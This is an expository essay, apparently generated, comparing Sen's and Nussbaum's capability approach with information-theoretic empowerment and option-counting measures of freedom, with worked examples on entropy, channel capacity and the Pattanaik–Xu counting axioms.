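# Real Freedoms and Channel Capacity: Sen's and Nussbaum's Capabilities Compared with Information-Theoretic Empowerment

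## What are capabilities, and why are they called real freedoms?

An AI assistant instructed to keep people's options open needs a way to measure those options. Economics and philosophy have the capability approach, which measures how well people are doing by the valuable things they are really free to do and be. AI research has empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later, whatever the outcomes are worth.

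The capability approach is the older of the two. It began with a lecture given at Stanford in 1979 by Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998. Sen thought that people comparing lives should look at what a person can actually do with the things they own. People usually skip this step, which comes between owning things and feeling satisfied, and look only at what the person owns or how satisfied they feel.

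His standard example is a bicycle. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) distinguishes four things in sequence: the bicycle, which is a commodity; transport, which is a characteristic of the bicycle; the rider's ability to get about; and the pleasure the rider may take in it. He places the standard of living at the third step. An owner whose disability prevents him from riding has the commodity and its characteristics but still cannot get about. He may be happy anyway, but his happiness does not give him that ability.

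The things a person actually does or is, such as cycling to work or being well nourished, are functionings. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, and the capability set holds all the combinations of functionings open to them. (Sen at first used the singular, "capability", for the whole set. The plural came later, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes.)

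Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how far a person can turn a good, such as a bicycle, into a functioning, such as riding it. They can be personal, like health or a disability, environmental, like the state of the roads, or social, like a norm against women cycling. They also affect nutrition, since someone with an intestinal parasite needs more food than her neighbour to be equally well nourished. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, explains the difference by saying that characteristics are features of goods and functionings are features of persons. A sack of rice can therefore nourish two people differently even though its nutrients are the same for both.

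Capabilities are called "real" freedoms to distinguish them from formal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but can't, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Another woman lives close to a polling station, but her country bars women from voting. Neither has the capability to vote. The absence of interference is therefore necessary for a capability, but not sufficient. This idea is older than Sen's work. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, find it in Marx and in the nineteenth-century British philosopher T. H. Green, who defined freedom as a power to do or enjoy "something worth doing or enjoying".

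Sen gives a reason to look at what people could do, even though it is much easier to look at what they do. He compares two people who are not eating. One is fasting for religious reasons and has food in the kitchen, while the other is starving because she has none. They may be equally undernourished, so comparing nourishment alone would rate them as equally well off, which seems wrong. We can account for the difference by giving some value to the capability set itself, including the options a person turns down. Or, as Sen suggests, we can treat choosing as one of the functionings, so that fasting and starving count as different ones. Basu and López-Calva conclude that we need to know at least the set a person could choose from and the option she ended up with. If a man stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida, it matters whether he preferred Poland, couldn't afford the trip or failed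 to get a visa.

### Sen's formalism

Sen put the idea into symbols in 1985, in his book *Commodities and Capabilities*. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, goes through the same steps in words:

1. Start with *x*, the list of goods a person has.
2. Apply *c*, which turns goods into their characteristics. The result is *c(x)*, and it is the same for everyone with those goods.
3. Apply *f*, a personal conversion function. Each *f* is one way in which this person, with this body and in these surroundings, could use the characteristics. Call the collection of all such ways *F*.
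4. The result, *b = f(c(x))*, is a list of functionings. It describes one life the person could lead.
5. Let *X* be all the bundles of goods the person could get. The capability set is then *Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X, f in F }*.

In other words, a person's capability set contains every life they could lead by using any bundle of goods they could get in any way they could use it. In *The measurement of capabilities*, Anand, Santos and Smith (2008) treat happiness as a further function of the person's functionings, and this function differs from person to person. Sen accepts that happiness matters, since feeling happy is itself a functioning, but he does not accept it as a proxy for the goods, uses and functionings it depends on.

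A small case, adapted from Saith's, shows what the symbols do. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a sack of rice and a bicycle, and for now neither can trade. The characteristics are nutrition and transport for both of them. Ana can ride, which burns energy, or stay at home, so her capability set is:

{(moderately nourished, mobile), (well nourished, at home)}

Ben cannot use his legs. Nothing he does with the bicycle will move him, and his set is:

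{(well nourished, at home)}

They have the same goods, and his set is only a part of hers. If Ana stays in today, they also have the same functionings, and the only difference is an option she isn't using. Because Ana can be mobile or well nourished but not both at once, the case also shows why Sen considers whole combinations of functionings rather than each ability separately.

If they can trade, Ben could give up his bicycle and half his rice for a wheelchair. This adds a second bundle to *X*, and his set gains (poorly nourished, mobile). He is still worse off than Ana because he has to give up food to be mobile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same double disadvantage: a disabled person can do less with given resources and must also spend some of them on getting around. The town could instead start a free bus service that takes wheelchairs. This would change *F*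 but not the goods Ana and Ben own, and both could then be well nourished and mobile.

An outsider only ever observes one *b*. The rest of *Q* consists of lives the person did not lead, and many researchers have argued that nobody can list them, according to Anand and colleagues, who dealt with this by surveying about 1,000 adults in Britain in 2005. They point to several kinds of question that bear on capability, such as whether someone has the use of a car when needed, or what prevents them from moving house. Asking people why they don't do something is especially useful, since it can distinguish someone who is fasting from someone who is starving. About 8 per cent of the sample came out at or near the bottom on almost every indicator. The answers give a rough idea of how large *Q* is, but not its contents, and they rely on people knowing their own options.

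The steps may also be harder to separate in practice than in theory. Clark, in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, drew on a survey of how ordinary people in South Africa think about a good life, and found the distinctions between commodities, functionings and utility less robust than Sen implies. Basu and López-Calva suspect that no formula could capture capability in full, but they don't think this makes the idea less useful, since utility and liberty have the same problem.

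### Why not income, primary goods or satisfaction?

Sen arrived at capabilities by eliminating the alternatives. The argument comes from the Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), and it is easier to follow with some numbers. Suppose we have 100 units of income to divide between two people. One has a disability and gets half as much satisfaction as the other from any given income. A utilitarian wants the largest total of satisfaction, so she keeps moving income around until one more unit would add the same amount for each person. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, she stops at 20 for the disabled person and 80 for the other. He gets less out of money, and for that reason he also gets less money. (Sen is careful to say that this result needs the disabled person to gain less from *extra* income, which won't always be true.)

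Someone who wants both people to be equally satisfied would reverse the split and give him 80. This looks better, but it depends on his being less satisfied than the other person. If he has a sunny temperament or expects a reward in the afterlife, he might already be just as satisfied, even though he still can't get about. Someone who wants equal satisfaction would then have no reason to give him anything extra.

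The American political philosopher John Rawls had proposed comparing people by primary goods instead of satisfaction. These are things that any rational person supposedly wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. On this view the man's cheerfulness no longer counts against him, but his disability is ignored too. He has the same goods as everyone else, so he has no claim to more than 50. Rawls worried that such hard cases distract our moral judgement. Sen replied that they do exist and that the problem goes well beyond them, because people differ in health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" about goods, because whether a person is well off depends on the relation between the person and the goods, and a list of goods describes only the goods. Sen concluded that if the disabled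 man has a claim to help, the reason must be that there are basic things he is unable to do.

Income has the same problem. In 1984, by the World Bank figures that Sen cites, South Africa had an income of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 per head and a life expectancy of 69. Sen admits that part of the gap comes from South Africa's unequal distribution of income, so the comparison is stronger evidence against using national averages than against using each person's own income. His argument against using personal income comes from Adam Smith. In eighteenth-century England even a poor person needed leather shoes to appear in public without shame, while in other times and places people could do so without them. The capability is the same, but it costs more in a richer society, so two people with equal incomes in different countries may be very unequally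 free. Sen therefore holds that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities and often relative in terms of goods.

### What "reason to value" adds

So far, a capability is just something a person really could do, but Sen usually adds that what counts is the freedom to lead a life one *has reason to value*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples that show why this addition is needed. Being able to buy a tenth brand of washing powder and being able to vote each add one option, but they hardly matter equally. And when a government wipes out malaria in a district, the residents do not obviously gain any options, and even lose the "option" of living with malaria, yet they are clearly freer to live well. These examples suggest that counting options is a poor way to rank sets of them, which is a long-running problem.

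The phrase also includes the word "reason", where an economist might have written "want". Valuing something involves reflection, and Saith reports Sen's complaint that measures of satisfaction neglect this reflection. A poor and undernourished woman may value a more comfortable life but have stopped wanting one because she doesn't expect to get it.

Capability theorists disagree about whether capabilities must be valuable by definition. If they must be, then a husband's freedom to beat his wife is not a capability, and a researcher studying domestic violence cannot use the concept to describe it. Critics of the value-laden definition, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out, would call any real freedom a capability and ask separately whether it is good, bad or neither. This seems better, because we can then reject someone's judgment of what a freedom is worth without rejecting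 their account of what a person can do.

The question of how to combine capabilities into one index remains. Sen already called this a serious problem in 1979, and he expected the weights to vary with the culture. He later left the choice of weights to public reasoning.

### Wellbeing and agency, opportunity and process

People also care about things other than their own lives going well. To account for this, Sen distinguishes wellbeing freedom from agency freedom (Keleher 2014, *Sen and Nussbaum*). Wellbeing freedom is the freedom to achieve the functionings that make up one's own wellbeing. Agency freedom is the freedom to bring about whatever goals one has chosen and has reason to pursue, such as protecting a forest or seeing one's children do well. The two can conflict. A nurse who leaves a safe job to work in a war zone is using her agency freedom in a way that reduces her wellbeing,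 and an assistant that protected only her wellbeing freedom would try to talk her out of it.

In Sen's view, a person can keep her agency freedom while others control what happens, so long as they do what she would choose and do it *because* she would choose it. She would not be freer if she had to decide which van collects each of her letters. Executors who follow a dead man's will act in this way, doing what he chose because he chose it.

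But Sen also counts it as a success for someone's agency when her goal comes about without her involvement, and Keleher objects to this. Suppose Alex wants a chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one by accident after picking up the wrong cake mix. Alex has got what she wanted, and perhaps her wellbeing has improved, but it is hard to see how her agency was involved. Keleher seems right, and the point matters for AI assistants because they do nearly everything on somebody else's behalf. An assistant that delivers what people want without regard to whether they chose it may satisfy them but add nothing to their agency.

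Sen also distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is about what a person is able to achieve, from the process aspect, which is about how it comes about. Keleher gives the example of a voter who intends to vote for candidate X. On election day, armed supporters of X force her to do so. She has done what she meant to do, but they have still violated her freedom. Capability sets belong to the opportunity aspect and are not meant to cover fair treatment, which Sen illustrates with life expectancy. Women generally live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so if equal capability for a long life were all that mattered, hospitals ought to favour men. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen rejects this because it would be unfair to women, even if it made the results more equal. Even a perfect measure of what people can achieve would therefore need something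 alongside it to cover how they, and others, come to achieve it.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher and the approach's other founder, fixes a list of central capabilities, which Sen declines to do. She derives the list from the idea of human dignity and holds that governments should write these capabilities into their constitutions and guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold. She also rejects Sen's distinctions between agency and wellbeing and between freedom and achievement, though she agrees that the things they distinguish are important. Some critics see this as a gap in her theory, but Keleher argues that she and Sen fundamentally agree and that she can account for agency without his terms. Readers are regularly confused by the term "basic capabilities", which Sen uses for the freedom to do the few things a person needs to stay out of poverty, and Nussbaum uses for the equipment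 people are born with, such as a newborn's potential for speech.

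## What does information-theoretic empowerment measure?

Sen and Nussbaum wanted to judge how well people are doing. Empowerment came from a different problem, which was how an animal or a robot should act when nobody has given it a goal. Designers usually write a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that the system can prefer some to others, but they need a new one for each machine and task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single function that would suit any body in any surroundings.

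Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noticed that many of the things animals and people strive for are useful for almost any purpose. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. Good players of the board game Othello try to have many moves available. The researchers concluded that, everything else being equal, you should "keep your options open". They turned this advice into a number using information theory, which the American engineer Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to work out how much information a communication line can carry.

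### From entropy to capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one happened. In general, if the outcomes have probabilities *p₁, p₂, …*, the entropy is

*H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since we can usually guess the result. This entropy is usually written *h(0.1)*.

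Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If *A* is an agent's action and *S* is the state of the world afterwards, then

*I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)*

where *H(S | A)* is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the action. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a high value needs both a wide variety of outcomes and actions with predictable effects. A roulette player sees plenty of variety, but her bets have no effect on where the ball lands, so the mutual information between the two is zero.

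A channel is whatever connects the signals someone sends to the signals that arrive. We can describe it by listing, for each signal sent, the probability of each signal received. How much information gets through also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel's capacity is the most information that can get through when the sender chooses those frequencies as well as possible.

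Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as the sender. Its actions are the signals sent, and the later state, as its own sensors report it, is the signal received. The agent's *n*-step empowerment in a state *s* is the capacity of this channel:

*Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ)*

The agent starts in *s* and takes *n* actions, and *Sₙ* is the state after the last one. The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of *n* actions.

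### Three small channels

A robot in a room with eight marked spots has one action for each spot, and each action always takes it to that spot. If it picks a spot at random, its final position has 3 bits of entropy, and knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the position. The mutual information between action and position is therefore 3 − 0 = 3 bits. It would be 1 bit if the robot used only two of the spots, equally often, and 0 if it always went to the same one. Eight outcomes can't have more than 3 bits of entropy, so 3 bits is the maximum mutual information, which is the robot's empowerment. Twenty more actions leading to the same eight spots would not increase it.

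Now suppose a lamp has a two-way switch that fails 10 per cent of the time, putting the lamp in the opposite state to the one chosen. If the agent chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp is on half the time, so its state has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knows the agent's choice still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about the lamp, which leaves *h(0.1)* = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the maximum for this switch. Choosing "on" 90 per cent of the time would give only 0.21 bits.

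A 10 per cent failure rate reduces the capacity by nearly half because an observer cannot tell when the switch has failed. If the lamp flashed red at every failure, the observer would know which results to disregard, and the capacity would be 0.9 bits. The switch works equally often in both cases, so capacity does not measure its success rate.

In the last case, which comes from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent has a hundred different actions, but as far as it can perceive, they all have the same result. The later state has no entropy, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits.

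### A score for states

The maximum in the definition measures how much the channel can carry and does not predict how the robot will behave. The robot achieves 3 bits only by choosing its spot at random, which a robot with a task would not do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this approach to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body and its connections to the world.

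Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the same point about people. They describe the maximising behaviour as a way to score a person's state, not as a model of what she will do. Someone who always sits in the same chair has the same empowerment as someone who tries a different one every day, if both can reach the same chairs.

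The score affects behaviour if an agent seeks out states where the score is high. Klyubin and colleagues tested this in 2008 on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right, and they computed its empowerment over ten pushes, which allows 1,024 sequences. Once the pole leans past a certain angle, it falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment there is zero. Empowerment is close to its highest when the pole is upright. At each step the agent made the push that led to the state with the higher empowerment, and this kept the pole balanced even though the agent had not been given that goal.

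### Acting blind and acting with feedback

The definition so far is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses all its actions in advance and carries them out without observing anything along the way. People rarely act like this. A driver who had to decide every turn of the wheel before leaving home would have little control over where she ended up. In the closed-loop version, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far.

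The difference between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can be large. Suppose a fault reverses a lamp's switch on half of all days, at random, and a sign beside the switch shows which kind of day it is. If an agent has to decide before it sees the sign, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the agent chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that can read the sign first can always get the result it chooses, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

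Feedback also creates a problem for the mathematics. Drivers brake when traffic lights turn red, so a driver's braking carries information about the lights, but she does not control them. Mutual information is symmetric and would count this as influence. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe a solution that the computer scientist Philippe Capdepuy proposed in 2011. He replaced mutual information with directed information, which respects the order of events:

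*I(A → S) = Σᵢ I(A₁ … Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁ … Sᵢ₋₁)*

At each step *i*, we measure how much information the actions so far provide about the new state beyond what the earlier states already provided, then add up these amounts. The red light came before the braking, so the braking adds nothing to the sum for that light.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version that scores the whole sequence of states. They explain that its value is never lower than that of the open-loop version, because an agent that can react can also follow a fixed plan, and the sequence includes the final state. In a deterministic world where the agent knows its starting point, feedback itself adds nothing, because the agent can work out in advance everything it will see.

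### Central places and two-way influence

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that researchers have called "empowerment". Potential empowerment is the channel capacity, or how much influence an agent could have. Effective empowerment is how much influence a particular set of behaviours actually has. A hiker who climbs to a peak where many trails meet gains potential empowerment, and hikers who then go down by different trails exercise it.

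Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is a kind of radius. Each way an agent could behave gives a probability distribution over later states. The centre is the distribution that is as close as possible to the furthest of these, and its distance from the furthest is the agent's empowerment. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution forecasts another. In the room with eight spots, the centre gives each spot one chance in eight, and it is 3 bits from each distribution that places the agent on a single spot with certainty. For the lamp with the silent fault, the centre is even odds, which is 0.53 bits from each of the 90:10 distributions the switch can produce. If every action leads to the same state, there is only one distribution and the radius is zero.

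States with high empowerment are therefore central, though they need not be in the physical middle. In one simulation, a key at the top of a hallway gave access to extra parts of the grid. The agent seeking empowerment picked up the key before going to the centre of the room.

Ji and colleagues also asked whether being in a central place helps an agent that will learn its goal later. If the number of states is finite and the rewards are equally likely to favour any of them, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the agent's expected reward. The guarantee fails if rewards vary mainly among states the agent can't influence, in which case even an agent with arbitrarily high empowerment can gain almost nothing from it.

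Abel and colleagues study influence in the other direction, defining an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Bob observes Alice's actions, so her influence on him is his plasticity towards her.

They prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and its empowerment over the same period can't exceed a fixed limit. Empowerment here means the influence a particular agent actually has, not the channel capacity. They illustrate the result with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse can be influenced most in the first room and has the most influence in the last.

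*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how to make an agent maximise its plasticity. Given a choice between a room where its moves worked reliably and one where every move took it to a random place, the agent went to the random one. In a smaller world with two states, it ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment, because its actions were entirely reactions to its surroundings.

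When a person's environment includes another agent, such as an AI assistant, empowerment measures the person's influence on the assistant but not the assistant's influence on the person. Low empowerment is also not always a bad sign. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's write-up of a talk by Abel, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out at the talk that young children have high plasticity and little empowerment, and that the balance shifts as they grow up.

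### What "value-neutral" means

Empowerment is value-neutral. It depends only on the probabilities that connect actions to states, not on how good the states are, so relabeling the outcomes does not change it. A person who can reach eight comfortable chairs has 3 bits of empowerment, and she still has 3 bits if seven of the chairs have a nail in the seat. A switch that always does the opposite of its label has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a switch that always works.

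Even death's low score doesn't depend on treating death as bad. Klyubin and colleagues suggested in 2005 that if a predator eats the agent, we should model this by giving all its later actions the same effect, so that its empowerment drops to zero. A patient under anaesthetic would also have zero empowerment for the next hour.

Klyubin and colleagues regard neutrality as the measure's main advantage because it lets the same definition apply to every task. They accept that high empowerment won't match every goal. Someone might want the pole on the cart to fall to the right, for example. But an agent can easily drop an upright pole and can't raise a fallen one, so upright is the better starting position if the agent doesn't yet know what it will be asked to do. This is a good argument for an agent with no information about its future goals. It is weaker when we know something about those goals,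 as we nearly always do with people, who don't want to be injured.

### The choices that remain

Someone still has to decide what counts as a state, and this choice can change the result a great deal. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid, where at each step it could move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. Then they added a box that the agent could push. If the agent's sensor reports the position of the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can bring about about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the sensor leaves out the box, the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can push the box just as well.

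*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that in deterministic worlds, an agent's empowerment over what it observes can't exceed its empowerment over the underlying states, and is lower whenever different end states look alike. Some researchers openly treat the sensor as a choice. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor picks out the parts of the state that the agent "seeks to control". A designer who makes this choice for a person is partly deciding what matters to her. If an assistant's model of her life includes where she is but not who is with her, being able to see her friends adds nothing to her empowerment score.

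The designer also has to decide how finely to describe the states. If we record only whether the robot is in the left or right half of its room, its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1. If we divide each of the eight spots into four, and the robot can reach each part reliably, its empowerment rises to 5 bits. In the 2008 paper, a real robot dog lay on a desk, tilted its head and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Klyubin and colleagues analysed a single recording several times, sorting the tilts and distances into different numbers of bins, and the dog's empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits.

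With continuous positions and no noise, an agent could reach infinitely many distinguishable states, and its capacity would be infinite. Researchers therefore assume some noise. According to a derivation in *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to mobile robots, the amount of noise changes every state's score equally, so it doesn't affect which states rank highest. This result depends on the noise being the same everywhere.

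A description of someone's life is unlikely to be so even. Suppose an assistant's software can distinguish sixteen arrangements of a woman's kitchen, but records only whether her front door is locked or unlocked. If she can bring about any of these states, her control over the kitchen is 4 bits and her control over the door is 1 bit, though she may care far more about being able to go out. The list of states has an effect similar to giving the kitchen a higher worth weight (a number for how much an option counts), even though nobody has assigned one.

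Finally, empowerment depends on the horizon, *n*, which Klyubin and colleagues call the main free variable in their model. They computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. With a horizon of one step, the scores range from 1 to 2.32 bits and depend only on how many walls surround each cell. With ten steps, they range from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze tend to score highest. Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in a room divided by a wall with a door in it. At a short horizon, the middle of each half could score highly, while at a longer one the location of the high scores depended on where the door was.

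A longer horizon can also reverse a judgement about whether an action raises or lowers empowerment. A predator chasing prey uses up time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short term, but if it catches the prey it will live longer and be able to do more. Similarly, an operation that puts someone in bed for a week but lets her walk properly afterwards lowers her empowerment over the week and raises it over the year. An assistant that maximised empowerment over a week would have a reason to advise against the operation.

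## Is empowerment a count of options?

Empowerment amounts to a count of options when every action has only one possible result. It is then the logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about, so it ranks situations in the same order as a simple count. Economists had studied such counts well before Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment in 2005, and most of the economists' arguments for and against counting apply to empowerment too.

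### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how we should rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

1. All sets with only one option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two sets, their ranking stays the same. It also stays the same if we remove an option that both sets contain.

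They proved that only the counting rule, which ranks sets by the number of options they contain, satisfies all three axioms. They called the rule a "naive principle", but anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept it.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof. If the options are drinks, {tea} and {milk} offer equal freedom by the first axiom. By the third axiom, adding coffee to both preserves this equality, so {tea, coffee} and {milk, coffee} offer equal freedom. {Coffee} and {juice} also offer equal freedom, and adding milk to both shows that {milk, coffee} and {milk, juice} do too. Therefore {tea, coffee} and {milk, juice} offer equal freedom, although they have no drink in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

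By the second axiom, {tea, coffee} offers more freedom than {tea}. Adding milk to both sets preserves this ranking, so a set of three offers more freedom than a set of two. Adding juice to both then shows the same for sets of four and three. Since all sets of the same size offer equal freedom, a larger set always offers more than a smaller one, which is the counting rule.

Foster then weakened the axioms to see which of them the result depends on most. If we require only that two options offer *at least as much* freedom as one, just one more ranking becomes possible, on which all sets are equal. If we also drop the part of the third axiom about removing options, which Foster finds hard to justify, we can count options up to a ceiling and ignore any beyond it. An eleventh brand of washing powder, for example, might then add nothing. But all these rankings still treat sets of the same size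 as equal, whatever is in them. Foster concludes that the result depends most on the first axiom.

### From options to bits

The link to empowerment is a short deduction, which generalises the case of the robot with eight spots. If each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, *H(S | A)* is zero, so empowerment is the highest entropy the later state can have. With *N* distinguishable states within reach, this gives

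*E = log₂ N*

The logarithm increases with *N*, so empowerment ranks situations the same way the counting rule does when the options are reachable states. It also satisfies the axioms. For example, a person who can reach only one state has 0 bits of empowerment, whether that state is a holiday or a prison cell.

The logarithm does matter when we take averages. Suppose an assistant can leave someone with four options for certain, or take a gamble that leaves her with either one option or nine, with equal probability. The gamble gives her five options on average, but only 1.58 bits, while the certain four give her 2 bits. An assistant that maximised the expected count would take the gamble, while one that maximised expected empowerment would leave her with the four options. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem covers only rankings of sets, so we can't use it to decide which assistant is right.

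With noise, empowerment is no longer equivalent to a count of options. Suppose a woman can take a shuttle to any of four places, but on one trip in four it takes her to one of the other three at random. Her empowerment over where she ends up is 2 − *h(0.25)* − 0.25 log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. Her neighbour can't use the shuttle but can reliably walk to either of two places, so he has more empowerment (1 bit) even though he can end up in only half as many places.

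Pattanaik and Xu assume that people control their choices completely, as Foster notes, following the economist Walter Bossert. We could try to extend their approach by treating each action as an option, however uncertain its result, but then empowerment no longer satisfies the third axiom, because adding the same option to two equal sets can make them unequal. For example, suppose a lamp has an "on" button, an "off" button and a button that turns it on or off with equal probability. Someone with only the "on" button has 0 bits of empowerment, and so does someone with only the random button. If each of them also gets the "off" button, the first person has 1 bit, but the second has only 0.32 bits, because when the lamp is off, an observer can't be sure which button she pressed.

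Empowerment in a noisy world is therefore a kind of count of options, reduced to account for the noise. Raising 2 to the power of the number of bits gives the equivalent number of perfectly reliable options, about 1.7 for the shuttle passenger.

### Three good options and three dreadful ones

Sen thinks that how much freedom people have depends partly on what their options are worth. Foster gives an example based on a 1990 work of Sen's. One set contains three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another contains three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Any preference the person might have would put every option in the first set above every option in the second. On the counting rule the two sets offer equal freedom, and if the person can reliably get whichever option she picks, each gives her 1.58 bits of empowerment. Sen's objection is that three dreadful options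 do not offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. (Foster himself uses the example to illustrate a ranking based on preferences, on which the first set does offer more.)

The objection is to the first axiom. If one wonderful option offers no more freedom than one dismal option, the proof implies that three wonderful options offer no more freedom than three dismal ones. Weakening the other axioms, as Foster did, would not answer the objection, because a count with a ceiling also ranks the two sets equally.

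Foster doesn't think the first axiom is always unreasonable. If we knew nothing about the options except that they were different, we would have little to go on apart from their number. But we usually know something about what people prefer, and he thinks anyone who still defends the axiom has to explain why we should ignore that knowledge. Klyubin and colleagues' case for neutrality is also weaker when we know something about preferences.

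Defenders of counting usually argue that a count measures how much freedom someone has, and that how good that freedom is is a separate question. Foster reports that Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the value of freedom in itself, apart from its use in getting what we want. We can say that someone who has to choose between three awful jobs is badly off without denying that she has three options. People who defend counting this way also need not think that more freedom is always better.

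Another advantage of counting is that it registers the loss of an option even when the person no longer wants it. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob adjusts by coming to prefer farming. He seems to have lost nothing if we judge his freedom by whether he can still get what he now likes best, but a count shows that he had two options and now has one. Costella argues that rankings based on preferences can deal with such cases, but a count gives the right answer here without modification.

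I think the defence works for a measurement but not for an objective. A statistician who reports that two people each have three options can also describe what the options are like. An assistant that maximises either the number of options or empowerment doesn't take this into account, so it would replace two excellent options with three dreadful ones.

### When are two options different?

A count also depends on how we tell options apart, just as empowerment depends on how we describe states. In a standard example, a commuter can travel by car or by red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits if we list the options as car, red bus and blue bus, but stays at 1 bit if we list them as car and bus.

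The axioms can't settle which list is right, because they apply to a list that somebody has already drawn up. They also make the problem worse, because under the second axiom adding a blue bus to a red one increases freedom, just as adding a car does.

One response is to look at how varied the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares sets of options by range as well as number, and considers what to do when the two conflict. A car and a bus might cover a wider range than buses in ten colours. But someone has to decide which differences contribute to the range.

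At a conference in 1994, the economist Ken Binmore raised the problem with the American philosopher Patrick Suppes, using the example of a vote between two candidates with essentially the same politics. Suppes (1996) answers in *The nature and measurement of freedom* by listing the properties that matter in a candidate. With *m* properties that each candidate either has or lacks, there are 2ᵐ possible types. We then count types instead of people, so Binmore's two candidates count as one option.

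This handles the buses as well, provided that colour is not on the list of properties. But Suppes admits that some properties matter more than others. A candidate's views on foreign policy matter more to nearly everybody than her views on the budget for national parks, so he suggests weighting the types differently. The measure is then no longer a neutral count. Even without weights, whoever draws up the list decides which differences count.

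### Measuring freedom by what people choose

Some researchers avoid listing everything a person *could* do by looking at what people actually do. In *An Essay on the Mathematical Theory of Freedom* (Gabor and Gabor, 1954, reprinted 1979), the physicist Dennis Gabor and his brother André, an economist, proposed a measure of "statistical freedom" that recognises an option only if at least some people in a population choose it.

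André Gabor explains the idea with a wine list. If no diner orders wine number 27, running out of it makes no difference to the diners' freedom. He accepts that some diners might be annoyed to see it struck off the list, but he doesn't think an objective measure should count their annoyance.

Variety alone isn't enough, though, because people may do different things only because they have to. In *The Concept of Statistical Freedom and its Application to Social Mobility*, Gabor (1955) imagines twenty people buying a morning paper. On the first day they all buy paper A, so there is no variety and the score is zero. On the second day paper A runs out after ten sales, and the other ten people have to take paper B. There is now as much variety as two papers allow, but the score is still zero. It would also be zero if there were plenty of both papers but every businessman bought A and every manual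 worker bought B, since we could predict each choice from the buyer's job.

Gabor therefore multiplies two numbers:

*freedom = diversity × independence*

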